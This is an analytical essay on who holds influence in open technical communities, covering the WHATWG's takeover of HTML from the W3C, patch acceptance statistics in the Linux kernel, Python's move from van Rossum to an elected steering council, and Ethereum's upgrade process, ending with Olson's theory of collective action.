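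At a W3C workshop in 2004, Ian Hickson, then at the browser maker Opera, argued for extending HTML. The participants voted against the idea 11 to 8, according to The History of the Web's *When Standards Divide*. People from Apple, the Mozilla Foundation and Opera then founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to extend HTML themselves. In its FAQ, the WHATWG says the W3C had shown little interest in HTML or in what working web developers needed.

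The W3C adopted the WHATWG's draft as the basis for its own work in 2007, let XHTML 2 lapse in 2009 and published HTML5 as a Recommendation in 2014. Market share alone doesn't explain this outcome, because most people in 2004 used Microsoft's Internet Explorer and Microsoft was not among the WHATWG's founders. XHTML 2 failed because no major browser maker supported it in its browser, while HTML5 extended a language that browsers and websites already used.

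Some people thought the WHATWG had pushed the W3C aside. In an exchange republished in *WHATWG, W3C, and HTML* (van Kesteren, 2011), Danny Ayers told Hickson it was easy to get the impression that the WHATWG had "subverted" the W3C's work. The W3C could continue with XHTML 2, but it could not make anyone implement it.

For several years the WHATWG and the W3C each published a version of HTML. The WHATWG updated its text continuously, while the W3C published numbered versions that it claimed were more stable. Anne van Kesteren, who edits WHATWG standards, argued in *W3C TPAC* (2012) that "more stable" usually meant a version with known bugs. His example was the Document Object Model (DOM), the interface through which a page's scripts read and change it. The W3C's latest Recommendation for the core of the DOM lacked features that browser makers and developers already cared about. In a statement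 posted by van Kesteren (2016), the editors of the WHATWG's HTML text, who had an obvious interest in saying so, wrote that the HTML community had "soundly ignored" the W3C's copy.

The dispute peaked in April 2018, when the W3C planned to approve version 4.1 of its DOM standard and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all opposed it. *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*, a ZDNet article from May 2019, reports that the standard did not move forward, even though the W3C had hundreds of other members. The case doesn't show how much it mattered that the objectors were browser makers, because the W3C's rules let a formal objection from anyone hold up a document. But the four companies had no intention of following the standard even if the W3C approved it.

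In May 2019 the W3C and the WHATWG agreed to have a single version of HTML and the DOM. The W3C said in its announcement, reproduced on Slashdot, that having two competing official texts was harmful to the community. The WHATWG writes the standards. A W3C working group raises issues, proposes solutions and takes WHATWG review drafts through the W3C's process to become Recommendations.

### Who controls the HTML standard now

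The WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) gives its Steering Group, made up of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the "final say in all matters" concerning the WHATWG. Only an organisation that develops a major browser engine and distributes it widely can join, and the existing members must agree unanimously to admit it. They decide most matters by consensus. If a member asks for a vote, a proposal needs two-thirds, which means three of the four companies. A single company can therefore keep out a new member but can't block an ordinary decision.

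Microsoft had its own browser engine when it signed the agreement, and it has kept its seat since moving Edge to Blink. According to WHATWG, the representatives are van Kesteren for Apple, Chris Wilson for Google, Diego González for Microsoft and Tantek Çelik for Mozilla. Van Kesteren used to represent Mozilla, according to Mozilla, so he is another standards expert who took long experience to a new employer.

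The WHATWG's *Workstream Policy* lets anyone take part in the group's work. People raise issues and suggest changes in public on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It is easier to join the discussion than at the W3C, where outsiders need to pay for membership or be invited to join a working group. However, only the editor of a standard, or a deputy the editor appoints, can change its text. Final authority rests with the four companies that make up the Steering Group, which appoints the editors and can remove them or overrule their decisions. A participant who disagrees with an editor can appeal to the Steering Group, which decides "in its sole discretion".

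The WHATWG's rules also give implementers a veto. A new feature needs the support of at least two implementers, although that support doesn't oblige them to build it. In *Working mode*, van Kesteren defended the requirement, arguing that without interoperability "we're writing fiction". Editors spend less time on text that browsers will never follow. The drawback for outsiders is that a proposal with wide support among developers can fail before anyone writes a specification.

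The same companies can agree to remove a feature that some websites rely on. When someone opposed a removal from the DOM standard in October 2025, van Kesteren (2025) replied that "you'd have to convince implementers", all of whom supported the removal. Two months earlier, Weisz (2025) had complained that another removal had gone from a discussion with "almost no positive support" to proposed changes in the text. Weisz asked for a mandatory public comment period and some evidence of support before a deletion could go ahead.

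### Costs, security and outside engineers

Browser makers have good reasons to refuse some features and remove others. They pay to build every feature and must maintain it for as long as websites use it. A feature that few people use can still contain a security flaw that puts all of a browser's users at risk.

In 2025 Mason Freed of Google asked publicly whether browsers should drop XSLT, an old language for converting XML documents into web pages. Many people accused Google of destroying part of the open web, but Eric Meyer said on an Igalia podcast that people who worked on other browsers had also suggested removing it. Researchers had found security problems in XSLT, the browsers relied on old software libraries to run it, and the engine makers doubted that many people used it.

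Brian Kardell of Igalia thinks that people overestimate the politics. In *Beyond Browser Vendors* (2019), he describes browser teams as ordinary departments with limited budgets, which choose each quarter what their engineers will work on. The same feature may take one browser's team twice as long as another's. As the backlog grows, teams have less time for outside ideas, though they still feel pressure to respond when a rival browser adds a feature. Kardell argues that this produces near-total domination of web standards by browser makers without anyone intending it. His account is plausible for features that nobody opposes, but it doesn't cover cases in which a company has a commercial reason to refuse.

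Outsiders can also get a feature into a browser engine by paying for the engineering, as happened with CSS Grid, a system for arranging a page in rows and columns. *Beyond Browser Vendors* traces Grid to a 1996 proposal. No browser shipped that proposal or the later versions from 2005 and 2009, but the printing industry found them useful and built its own software to run them, so a web standard can sometimes have value without browsers. Microsoft shipped a version of grid layout in Internet Explorer 10, but it had problems and progress stopped. Engineers at Igalia then did most of the work on Grid in both WebKit and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and the financial data company Bloomberg paid for it. Grid arrived in the main browsers at about the same time in 2017.

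This was possible because the engines' code is now open, so a company can pay for a feature that browser makers don't object to but haven't had time to build. Igalia sells this service, so Kardell has an interest in promoting it. Kardell has since become a member of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group for 2026 to 2028, according to W3C. But browser makers still review outsiders' code and take part in decisions about maintaining it.

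The route is also expensive. dpk.land's *On the Web standards process*, an undated essay by a critic who also attacks Encrypted Media Extensions (a standard for copy-protected video), describes what happens when an independent author proposes an idea. The editors first object to how the proposal is presented, then say the problem isn't theirs to solve, and finally say browser makers won't implement it. The critic knew of no significant HTML feature that had come from anyone other than a standards editor, a browser maker or a large corporation. CSS Grid fits this pattern, since Bloomberg is a large corporation.

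## Who has the last word in Linux and Python?

Browser makers have power over web standards because websites depend on their products, but in Linux and Python, certain people officially have the last word. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991, still controls what goes into the main version of the kernel. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, had the final say over the language until he resigned in 2018, and an elected council now has it. In both projects, though, the people at the top have mostly approved choices that others had already made. Finding out who has influence therefore means looking at who makes those choices and who employs them.

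### How a patch reaches Torvalds

The Linux kernel long ago grew too large for one person to check. Release 7.3, which came out on 18 October 2026, contained 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, both records, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

According to the Linux kernel documentation, a developer posts a patch and revises it in response to comments, and then the maintainer of the relevant subsystem, such as networking or memory management, may accept it into their own copy of the source code. Large subsystems have more than one layer of maintainers. Wireless patches, for example, go into a wireless maintainer's copy before the networking maintainers take them. Accepted patches from across the kernel also go into a shared test version called linux-next, where developers can see whether the patches conflict.

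A new release begins with a merge window of about two weeks, when the top-level maintainers ask Torvalds to pull the patches they have collected. The main version takes in close to 1,000 changes a day during this window. For the next six to ten weeks Torvalds accepts little except fixes, and then he publishes the release.

Nobody can read 1,000 patches a day carefully, so Torvalds mostly relies on the subsystem maintainers, who in turn trust the maintainers below them. He can still refuse something a maintainer has accepted, but for most patches the first maintainer's decision is the one that matters.

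Each Linux patch records who accepted it. The author adds a sign-off line certifying that they have the right to contribute the code. AI agents may not add one because only a human can certify a patch (Constantin, 2026, *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*). A maintainer who accepts someone else's patch adds a sign-off too, so counting the non-author sign-offs shows who let the patches in.

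### Writing patches and accepting them

Jonathan Corbet, editor of LWN, a news site for Linux developers, publishes counts of both kinds. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) covers the February 2026 release, which contained 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers. Of those developers, 333 were contributing for the first time, and Corbet could identify 227 employers.

The two counts rank the companies very differently:

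| Organisation | Share of changes written (%) | Share of non-author sign-offs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1 | 9.5 |
| Google | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Red Hat | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Renesas | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| AMD | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Meta | 2.6 | 11.8 |
| Linaro | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Arm | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Ten largest named organisations in each count | 49.1 | 68.5 |

Meta ranks tenth among the named organisations by changes written and first by sign-offs. Arm, the chip designer, wrote 200 changes, and its employees accepted 1,171 from other people. Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, wrote 741 changes and accepted 174.

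The Herfindahl index shows the same pattern. If people with no known employer count as separate, tiny contributors, the index is roughly 350 points for kernel authorship and 590 for acceptance, equivalent to about 29 and 17 companies of equal size. Both values are far below the level at which a competition authority would call a market concentrated.

Who accepts patches is a better guide to influence than who writes them. Authors can only propose changes, and a maintainer can refuse them, ask for a different design or leave them waiting, whether they come from colleagues or competitors. Later patches then have to fit the code the maintainer has already accepted.

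Counts of patches written also depend heavily on what a company sells. Chipmakers need Linux to run on their hardware, so they write a lot of code, most of which concerns nobody else. Code for AMD's new graphics hardware made up about a third, by size, of the changes in the first test version of Linux 7.3, largely because it included huge files of hardware definitions. Those files gave AMD no say over how Linux handles memory or networking. In 6.19, the developer who changed the second-most lines was a first-time contributor who had submitted one large driver for a MediaTek chip.

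The gap between writing changes and accepting them is wider for individuals than for companies. The ten people who wrote the most changes in Linux 6.19 account for about 12 per cent of the total, and the ten who accepted the most account for 35 per cent. Two of those who accepted the most, Jakub Kicinski and Mark Brown, together accepted nearly 15 per cent. Reviewing is spread about as widely as writing, and the ten busiest reviewers have about 15 per cent of the credits. Charles Keepax reviewed 310 patches, more than four a day, but a reviewer's approval doesn't put a patch into the kernel.

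Sign-off counts have the same weaknesses as other counts. They leave out patches that maintainers rejected, and a spelling correction counts the same as a new scheduler.

Rankings can mislead. In *More development statistics*, Kicinski recalls getting into the top ten through routine reorganisation of code, which evidently pleased several managers. A list of the top 20 also leaves out nearly everyone, since about 700 people join the discussion on the networking list alone during each release.

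A company's standing also depends on which code is counted. Oracle's *chart topping contributions to linux kernel* tries a narrow definition of the core kernel that leaves out filesystems. By that definition, Oracle ranked between second and ninth in releases 6.2 to 6.11, and its share ranged from 2.2 to 10.6 per cent.

### Does the influence belong to the company or the maintainer?

Most of Meta's share comes from Kicinski, a networking maintainer who accounts for 991 of the company's 1,544 sign-offs. If Kicinski moved to another company and kept the same role, Meta's share would drop from 11.8 to about 4 per cent. Arm depends even more on one person, Mark Brown, who accounts for 946 of its 1,171 sign-offs. Without Brown, Arm's share would be less than 2 per cent.

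A company can therefore gain a large share of acceptances by hiring a maintainer, without writing any more code. The kernel documentation says that companies setting up a kernel team often try to hire well-known developers, which it calls effective but expensive. It suggests that training existing staff is often more profitable in the medium term. Neither approach guarantees the company favourable decisions. A maintainer who accepted bad patches from colleagues would risk losing the trust of Torvalds and everyone else in the chain.

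The companies at the top have changed completely since 2009. LWN reported that employees of Red Hat or Novell signed off 49.8 per cent of the patches in release 2.6.31, published that year. Red Hat's share was 38.7 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent in release 6.19. The person with the most sign-offs in 2.6.31 was David Miller, who ran networking and worked for Red Hat. The person with the most sign-offs now also comes from networking, but works for Meta.

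Acceptance has also become much less concentrated. The top ten individuals had about 53 per cent of sign-offs in 2009 and have 35 per cent now. In 6.8, more than half of the patches passed through five companies (Corbet, 2024, *Development statistics for 6.8*), while in 6.19 it took six to reach half. Companies have less reason than in 2009 to worry about one rival controlling Linux, even though maintainers remain a much smaller group than authors.

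Maintainers can also lose their position because of their employer. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases, removed about a dozen people, most with Russian email addresses, from the kernel's official list of maintainers. In the patch he gave little explanation beyond "various compliance requirements", and wrote that those removed could return if they provided enough documentation. Torvalds refused to reverse the change. James Bottomley, another kernel developer, later explained that people whose employers were subject to US sanctions could not be on the list.

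The removal was unrelated to the quality of anyone's work, and no community discussion preceded it. Both Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman work for the Linux Foundation, a US non-profit, so the people who run the kernel are subject to American law wherever its contributors live. The removal affected few people compared with the thousands of developers who work on each release. Still, a government that takes no part in the project partly controls who can be a maintainer.

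### Newcomers, and what happens if Torvalds leaves

The number of first-time contributors rose from 333 in Linux 6.19 in February to 489 in 7.0 in April and 807 in 7.3 in October. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, called the reason "anybody's guess" but suspected that many of the newcomers were using AI tools to find bugs and write patches. The growth doesn't mean that more people share authority. In 2026, Kicinski described the networking maintainers as "completely overwhelmed", and a maintainer with too many patches to read has more discretion over which ones get attention.

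Most newcomers don't stay long enough to become maintainers. Corbet followed the 5,424 people who first contributed during the Linux kernel's 5.x series, between 2019 and 2022. Of these, 36 per cent contributed to only one release and another 16 per cent to only two. About a third contributed to at least four, and just under 20 per cent were still contributing in 2025.

That group is around a thousand people, so the core isn't closed to newcomers. Two of the 5,424 had contributed to every release since they arrived. A developer who leaves after fixing one bug that annoyed them hasn't necessarily failed to get in, because that fix may be all they wanted.

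The Linux kernel project had no written plan for replacing Torvalds until 2026. Williams (2026) proposed one in *Documentation*, a patch sent to the kernel's mailing lists that January. The resulting document, *Linux kernel project continuity* (Linux kernel documentation), notes that more than 100 maintainers work through their own repositories and that only the final step, merging changes into the main repository, is centralised. Others handled that step for release 4.19 in 2018, when Torvalds took a break.

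If the people in charge of the main repository can't continue or arrange a handover, an organiser must start a discussion within 72 hours. The organiser is whoever ran the last Maintainers Summit, an invitation-only meeting, or else the chair of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board. The summit's invitees then meet with the board, and within two weeks they tell the rest of the community the next steps.

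The plan leaves the existing core to choose one or more successors and doesn't name any itself. The invitees may bring in other maintainers if they think it necessary, but the thousands of other contributors and the companies that use Linux don't get a vote.

### How van Rossum made decisions

For more than two decades, van Rossum led Python as its "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title the community gave him. *Influence of Roles in Decision-Making during OSS Development* (Sharma, Savarimuthu and Stanger, 2021) examines how he used the position, drawing on 1,553,564 emails from six Python mailing lists sent between March 1995 and his resignation on 12 July 2018. Of these, 91,311 concerned the 466 PEPs, Python's numbered proposals.

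Anyone could propose a change, and ordinary contributors wrote about as many PEPs as core developers, the people with the right to change Python's code directly. But Sharma and colleagues count 415 PEPs that were van Rossum's to decide and 51 that he gave to someone else, called a BDFL delegate. The delegate was an ordinary contributor only twice.

Counting all 415 PEPs overstates van Rossum's share, because some never reached a decision, including some that their authors withdrew. For the 248 PEPs that were accepted or rejected, Sharma and colleagues put his share at 73 per cent. Nearly half of the 51 delegated PEPs were discussed mostly on a mailing list about packaging and distributing Python software, and Nick Coghlan, a core developer, decided most of those.

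One of the researchers read the emails about the 248 PEPs and picked out 300 sentences that gave a reason for the outcome. When the community had reached a recognisable view, van Rossum or his delegate went along with it 99 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues conclude that he mostly "rubber stamps" decisions that come from the core developers.

He did decide some matters himself. When opinion was split, he accepted 15 proposals and rejected 10. In another 18 cases he ruled by decree before the discussion had finished, accepting 6 and rejecting 12. These 43 cases were about 17 per cent of the 248. He also rejected 18 other proposals that had little chance of success, mostly because he disliked the syntax.

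PEP 308 proposed a short way of writing "this value if a condition holds, otherwise that one" in Python. Van Rossum rejected it in 2003 because no overwhelming majority supported it. In 2005, after a long discussion, he decided to add such an expression anyway.

The 99 per cent figure probably makes van Rossum look more passive than he was. He was often the one who judged whether the community had reached a view, and his own explanations form part of the evidence. He also joined the discussion of 406 of the 415 PEPs and sent 7,757 messages about them, more than any other individual, so his opinions may have helped to create the consensus he then approved. A prominent core developer told the researchers that their list of reasons looked good, but this person had made some of the decisions, having served as a delegate 14 times.

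The community view was also mainly the core developers' view. When they disagreed with Python's users, van Rossum normally sided with the core developers.

### From one leader to a council of five

PEP 572 ended this arrangement. It added an operator, written `:=`, that lets a programmer name a value in the middle of a larger expression. Supporters said it would remove repetition from common kinds of code. Opponents thought it made Python harder to read, and readability is much of the reason people choose the language. The feature was small and optional, but the argument ran for months and became bitter.

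Van Rossum accepted the proposal in July 2018 and resigned days later, saying he had never had to fight so hard for one. He appointed no successor and left the core developers to work out how to govern themselves.

The core developers wrote seven competing proposals for governing Python. One would have chosen a new single leader, another would have done without a central authority, and a third would have given oversight to a council of people who weren't core developers. In December 2018 they voted for an elected steering council, which took over van Rossum's power to accept and reject PEPs.

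The first council, elected in early 2019, consisted of van Rossum, Coghlan, Barry Warsaw, Brett Cannon and Carol Willing. In the figures that Sharma and colleagues collected, van Rossum, Coghlan, Warsaw and Cannon, in that order, sent the most messages for the 415 PEPs that van Rossum had kept for himself. The election therefore changed little at first, since it gave four of the five seats to people who already had most of the informal influence.

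Power did spread over the following years, though within the same electorate. Van Rossum left after one term. By 2025 Warsaw was the only member of the first council serving, and he had returned after a two-year break. Pablo Galindo Salgado, who had become a core developer only in 2018, joined the council for 2021. The core developers can also vote a council out, whereas when van Rossum had the last word they could only persuade him or develop a fork, a separate version of Python under different control.

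People who write programs in Python still have no vote, and companies that depend on it have none except through the core developers they employ. The council may matter most when the core developers can't agree. Van Rossum used to settle those disputes using his own judgement. Five people now settle them, and the losing side can try to replace those five a year later.

### Who pays for the work

The council can accept a proposal but can't order anyone to build it, so companies that employ developers can influence which proposals are realistic.

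The clearest case is PEP 703, by Sam Gross, an engineer at Meta. Python's standard interpreter has a global interpreter lock, which allows only one thread to run Python code at a time. The lock keeps the interpreter simple and safe, but a program must split itself into separate processes to use several processor cores at once. PEP 703 proposed a version of Python without the lock. The change touched much of the interpreter's internals, slowed single-threaded programs, and required maintainers of many add-on libraries to adapt their code.

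In July 2023 Meta promised three engineer-years of work by the end of 2025 if the council accepted the proposal. Later that month the council announced that it intended to accept, and it formally did so in October. It cited broad community support, planned a gradual introduction and kept the option of abandoning the change if it proved too disruptive. The version without the lock was released as an experiment in Python 3.13 in 2024. It became an officially supported option in Python 3.14 in 2025, while the standard version kept the lock.

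The order of events fits the idea that Meta bought the decision, but a more ordinary explanation is that the council wanted the feature for its own reasons and had good cause to wait for an offer like Meta's. The main worry about PEP 703 was that it would leave volunteers with years of extra work, and Meta offered to do some of it. Either way, three engineer-years is a small commitment for a company of Meta's size, and the council would have found it harder to accept an equally good proposal from someone without a wealthy employer.

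Companies can withdraw support just as quickly. From 2021 Microsoft paid for a team that worked on making Python faster and included van Rossum, who had joined the company in 2020. Python 3.11, the first release to include much of the team's work, ran about 25 per cent faster on average than the previous version. In May 2025 Microsoft ended its support for the project and laid off three of the core developers who worked on it: Eric Snow, Irit Katriel and Mark Shannon, the project's technical leader.

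The council had no part in Microsoft's decision, and Python lost a good deal of expert time with almost no warning. Volunteers and developers at other companies took over some of the work. The three developers remained core developers because that status belongs to the individual, so they could still change Python's code and vote for the next council.

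## Who decides how Ethereum changes?

The Ethereum blockchain holds a currency called ether and programs that anyone can add. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who first proposed it, helped launch it in 2015 and still works on its design.

A small group writes most of the changes to Ethereum, even though Ethereum has the kinds of safeguards people often propose for bodies that a few participants dominate. Its records are public, everyone who runs the software can refuse a change, and owning ether gives no vote on the rules. Nobody has the formal final say that Torvalds has over Linux or the steering council has over Python.

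### From proposal to hard fork

A change to Ethereum's basic rules starts as a Core EIP. Its author usually discusses it on a public forum, then presents it to the client teams on one of the All Core Developers calls. The teams look for rough consensus and may reject a proposal if its benefit is too small for the work. *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) lists the proposals for Hegotá, an upgrade now in planning, as proposed, considered, scheduled or declined.

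The Ethereum Foundation, a Swiss non-profit, pays for much of Ethereum's development. Its protocol staff expect a proposal to have a prototype and to have run on a test network before it becomes a formal candidate for an upgrade, and a bad result can send it back to research (*EF Protocol*, 2026).

Several independent teams then have to add the change to their clients, the programs that run Ethereum. *Introduction to Ethereum governance* lists eleven clients, five that process transactions and six that agree on the order of blocks, and each computer on the network runs one of each kind. The teams bundle approved changes into a hard fork, an upgrade that is incompatible with the old software, so the people who run these computers must install it by a set time. Those who don't are left on the old chain, which can survive as a separate currency if enough people stay on it.

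Application standards, known as ERCs, skip all this. Ethereum's token format and its standard for AI agents take effect when applications adopt them.

It is hard to list who holds authority on the calls, because "core developer" is a reputation, not a formal position. For *Running Code or Better Code?*, Ungureanu (2026) interviewed 65 members of the community between 2020 and 2023, one of whom guessed he was a core developer "because people say I am". Core developers also review many proposals informally before their authors submit them, so some ideas fail without leaving a formal record.

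### Who writes the changes?

In 2018 Sarah Azouvi and colleagues at University College London counted who wrote and discussed the code of Ethereum and Bitcoin. One developer had written about 20 per cent of the files in Ethereum's software, compared with 7 per cent for Bitcoin, according to CoinDesk's *Major Blockchains Are Pretty Much Still Centralized, Research Finds* (2018). *Taxonomy of Centralization in Public Blockchain Systems* (2020), a literature review, describes Buterin's share of EIP contributions in the team's data as the "vast majority". Participation was about as uneven in the programming languages Clojure and Rust, whose developers make no special claim to decentralisation.

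By 2024 a small group had replaced the leading author. In *Decentralized Crypto Governance?*, Fracassi, Khoja and Schär examined the public record of EIPs, the network of their co-authors, and changes to the client software. Ten people had proposed 68 per cent of the Core EIPs that Ethereum had implemented. In each client, about ten people on average had made 80 per cent of the changes.

The 68 per cent figure overstates how much the ten wrote if it counts every proposal that had at least one of them among its authors. If five proposals had three authors each, and one person co-wrote all five, that person would be behind 100 per cent of the proposals but may have written only a third of the text. Ethereum had also implemented only several dozen Core EIPs by then, so a few busy people could account for a large part of the list. The ten busiest authors in Linux 6.19 had a much smaller share,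 but of a far longer list in which many changes were tiny.

The client figure is less alarming than it sounds. If ten people make four-fifths of the changes to each of the eleven clients, and nobody works on two, then about 110 people make four-fifths of all the changes, and the ten who work on one client can't change another.

Fracassi and colleagues also found that proposals were more likely to succeed if their authors had a larger following, were more engaged in the community or worked for certain companies. As at the IETF, these correlations don't show that reputation swayed anyone. An engineer at a client company may know what the teams can build, and a successful proposal may bring its author a following.

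Fracassi and colleagues report that concentration was falling slowly. But Koetter (2024), reporting on the same research in *Unveiling Ethereum's governance*, says the Foundation's share of Core EIPs had grown since 2019 to more than 40 per cent. Concentration among individuals and concentration among employers can move in opposite directions, as they seem to have done at the IETF. Koetter adds that a link to the Foundation didn't make a proposal more likely to succeed, so the Foundation appears to have increased its share mainly by proposing more.

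Four Pillars (2026), a crypto research firm, found that new authors accounted for 27.5 per cent of the proposals other than ERCs in the first half of 2026. The previous low was 34.1 per cent, in 2019. There were only 40 such proposals, so new authors appear to have written 11 of them, and if they had written three more, the share would have been above the old low. If the share is similar in the second half of the year, the drop will be harder to attribute to chance.

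### How outsiders stopped ProgPoW

Until September 2022, Ethereum relied on mining, in which computers race to solve puzzles for the right to add the next block. Manufacturers had begun to sell specialised machines that beat the graphics cards many miners used. ProgPoW, a 2018 proposal, would have changed the puzzle to narrow that advantage. The crypto company Galaxy included ProgPoW as one of seven case studies in a report on Ethereum's governance.

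Developers on the calls tentatively approved ProgPoW in January 2019, pending outside audits, and in February 2020 they agreed to include it in an upgrade planned for that summer. Application developers, investors and other users signed a public petition against it. They objected that the calls had settled a contentious matter while few people were watching, and warned that the network could split. The developers shelved ProgPoW in early March, about two weeks after scheduling it, and Ethereum stopped using mining two years later.

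The petitioners had no formal veto, but client teams could leave out the code, node operators could decline to install it, and application teams and users could keep using the old chain. A new chain without them would have been worth little, so the threat of refusal was enough. An informal ballot weighted by ether had strongly favored ProgPoW in 2019, so token wealth didn't settle the matter either.

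The developers could give up this fight fairly easily because they already planned to end mining. When many of them badly wanted a change, the objectors lost. In 2016 someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, and drained more than 3.6 million ether. Leading developers proposed a hard fork to return the money. The proposal won over 85 per cent of a vote weighted by ether, though turnout was very low and *Introduction to Ethereum governance* notes that most people didn't know about the vote. The objectors kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic, but most users and applications left it.

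Some refusals to adopt a change count for far more than others. Fracassi and colleagues single out the issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a currency such as the dollar. If the chain splits, an issuer can honour its tokens on only one of the two chains, and the tokens on the other become worthless. Before Ethereum gave up mining, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, announced that it would support only the upgraded chain. A large issuer therefore has something close to the implementer veto that browser makers have, even though it doesn't write the rules.

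Node operators can also start a change if it needs no new code. Validators, the operators who put up ether as a deposit and add new blocks, can adjust the cap on how much computation fits into a block. In 2024 two people from outside the client teams campaigned for a higher cap, which pushed the Foundation and the teams to test larger blocks. The cap rose from 30 million to 36 million units in February 2025, after enough validators had changed their settings.

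So people outside the core can stop some changes and occasionally start one, but this has not brought many more of them into writing Core EIPs. Operators can reject an upgrade without having the skills to write one. Public records are also of limited help, because most people who can read a proposal can't judge it. One community organiser told Ungureanu that he understood perhaps 10 per cent of what the core developers said, and trusted them because they had shown that they cared about Ethereum. Ethereum is only one case, and without these checks its core might have been even smaller.

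### The circle around Buterin

A larger group of authors could still follow one person's lead. Péter Szilágyi, who had led the development of Geth, the most widely used client for processing transactions, made that charge in October 2025, when he published a letter he had sent to the Foundation's leaders in May 2024. He argued that Buterin's attention and money largely determined which projects succeeded, and that the same few people repeatedly invested in or advised them. He also complained that the Foundation's pay was unfairly low, which he said pushed staff to look for income elsewhere, creating conflicts of interest and giving outside companies a way to capture the protocol.

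The worry about outside income was plausible. In the month he sent the letter, two prominent Ethereum figures were accused of taking multimillion-dollar token packages from a new protocol that critics saw as a possible risk to the whole network, according to Ungureanu.

After the letter appeared, Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of Polygon, and Andre Cronje, a co-founder of Sonic, also voiced disappointment with the Foundation, as Zen reported for the news site PANews. Both run blockchain projects, so they have an interest in how the Foundation spends its money and attention. Buterin answered Nailwal with a conciliatory post.

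Szilágyi saw the Foundation from the inside for years. He also fell out with it over a second Geth team that he said it had set up in secret, but he wrote the letter before that dispute. The finding that a link to the Foundation didn't improve a proposal's chances counts against the simplest version of his charge. It has little bearing on the rest, because he was mostly describing which projects get money and attention, and the record of EIPs doesn't cover that. Drawing on cases that include Bitcoin, *The myths of blockchain governance* (Ferreira, 2026) argues more broadly that blockchains have become technocracies in which developers, foundations and companies have disproportionate control.

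Developers now choose upgrades in a more orderly way. The Ethereum Foundation's *Hegota Upgrade EIP Proposal Timelines* (2025) describes a process that starts with the main features, or "headliners". Anyone could propose one during a four-week window. Developers would then spend about three weeks choosing on their calls, and allow another 30 days for smaller proposals. The letter can't have prompted this, because developers had already chosen the headliners of the previous upgrade, Glamsterdam, in much the same way earlier in 2025.

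The Foundation has also shrunk. In June, the Ethereum Foundation's *The EF's new structure* (2026) announced that 54 people, about a fifth of the organisation, were leaving. The day before, five former Foundation researchers had launched an independent laboratory, Ethlabs, according to imToken's *Beyond the Ethereum Foundation* (2026). Departures like these spread influence across more employers, but they don't add new people to the core. Four Pillars worries that they may even make the core harder to join, since much of what a newcomer needs to learn, such as why developers rejected a design years ago, is known only to people who were there.

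Those who remain still have a lot of say in what gets discussed. In September 2026 the Foundation's protocol staff, about 60 people, graded the 62 proposals for Hegotá and published a single joint verdict for the first time. The tier list in the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) marks two proposals as must-ship and 28 as declined. The calls had already chosen both must-ship proposals as headliners. The staff scored each proposal from 0 to 4, then argued over the scores in a working session and sometimes overturned them. A proposal to disable an old instruction called SELFDESTRUCT averaged 1.5 but was placed in the second-highest tier because the engineers who maintain that part of the system wanted the instruction gone. Another proposal averaged 2.33, but the staff declined it because nothing in this upgrade would use it.

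The list is not binding. The staff published average scores but not each team's grades. The Geth team published its own ranking. In the forum post *EIP-8081*, Justin, Thomas and colleagues, a four-person Foundation team that includes Buterin, set out the proposals they preferred. But all three lists come from people the Foundation pays or works closely with, and the other client teams have to decide how far to follow them.

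The Foundation's long-term plans also narrow the choice of changes. Its staff want Ethereum to withstand attacks by quantum computers by December 2029, and they call that deadline non-negotiable until at least January 2027. They therefore want almost no other changes to how the network agrees on blocks, even good ones. An outside author whose proposal doesn't help meet the deadline will probably have to wait.

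The staff held back on one subject, the creation of new ether. EIP-8363 would reduce the net amount that the network creates, which affects everyone who holds the currency. All four graders gave it zero, but the Ethereum Foundation wrote that the scores were not a judgement on its merits and that its protocol staff were not the "right and sole body" to give direction on the question. They called for a process with more participants but did not say who would run it.

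## Why does open entry produce a small core?

The IETF, the W3C, Linux, Python and Ethereum have very different rules, but in each of them a small group does much of the work or makes most of the decisions. There are at least four possible explanations. A large company may gain enough from a standard to pay for writing it, while a small user doesn't. Readers short of time may favour names they already know. Early advantages may compound. Growing organisations may leave authority with the people who got there first. All of these could be true at once, along with the more benign explanation that the people in the core are better at the work or do more of it.

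### Who gains enough to pay

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a shared interest often fail to act on it when the result would be a collective good, meaning something everyone in the group can enjoy once somebody has provided it. A published standard is a collective good because a company can build products on it without having helped to write it.

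Olson expected one member of a group to provide the good alone if that member's own gain exceeds the whole cost. If the good is worth $V$ to the group, member *i* receives a fraction $F_i$ of that value, and the good costs $C$, the condition is

$$F_i V > C$$

Suppose fixing a flaw in a protocol costs 300,000 dollars, mostly for an engineer's time. The fix would be worth 2 million dollars to one equipment manufacturer and 2,000 dollars to each of 1,000 small users, or 4 million dollars in total. The manufacturer would receive half of that total, so it would pay for the fix and end up 1.7 million dollars better off. Each user would receive 0.05 percent of the total, and none would spend 300,000 dollars to gain 2,000.

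The users could split the cost at 300 dollars each, and each would still come out 1,700 dollars ahead. But each does better if the other 999 pay, because one missing payment won't stop the fix. Someone would also have to find the users, get them to agree and collect the money, and Olson argued that the cost of organizing grows with the size of the group. So no user has a reason to send an engineer, even though together they have as much at stake as the manufacturer.

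In this case the users do well because they get the fix for nothing, an example of what Olson called a tendency for the small to "exploit" the great. They do worse when their interests differ from the manufacturer's. If they prefer a simpler design that also runs on a competitor's equipment, only the manufacturer has someone at the meeting to argue its side.

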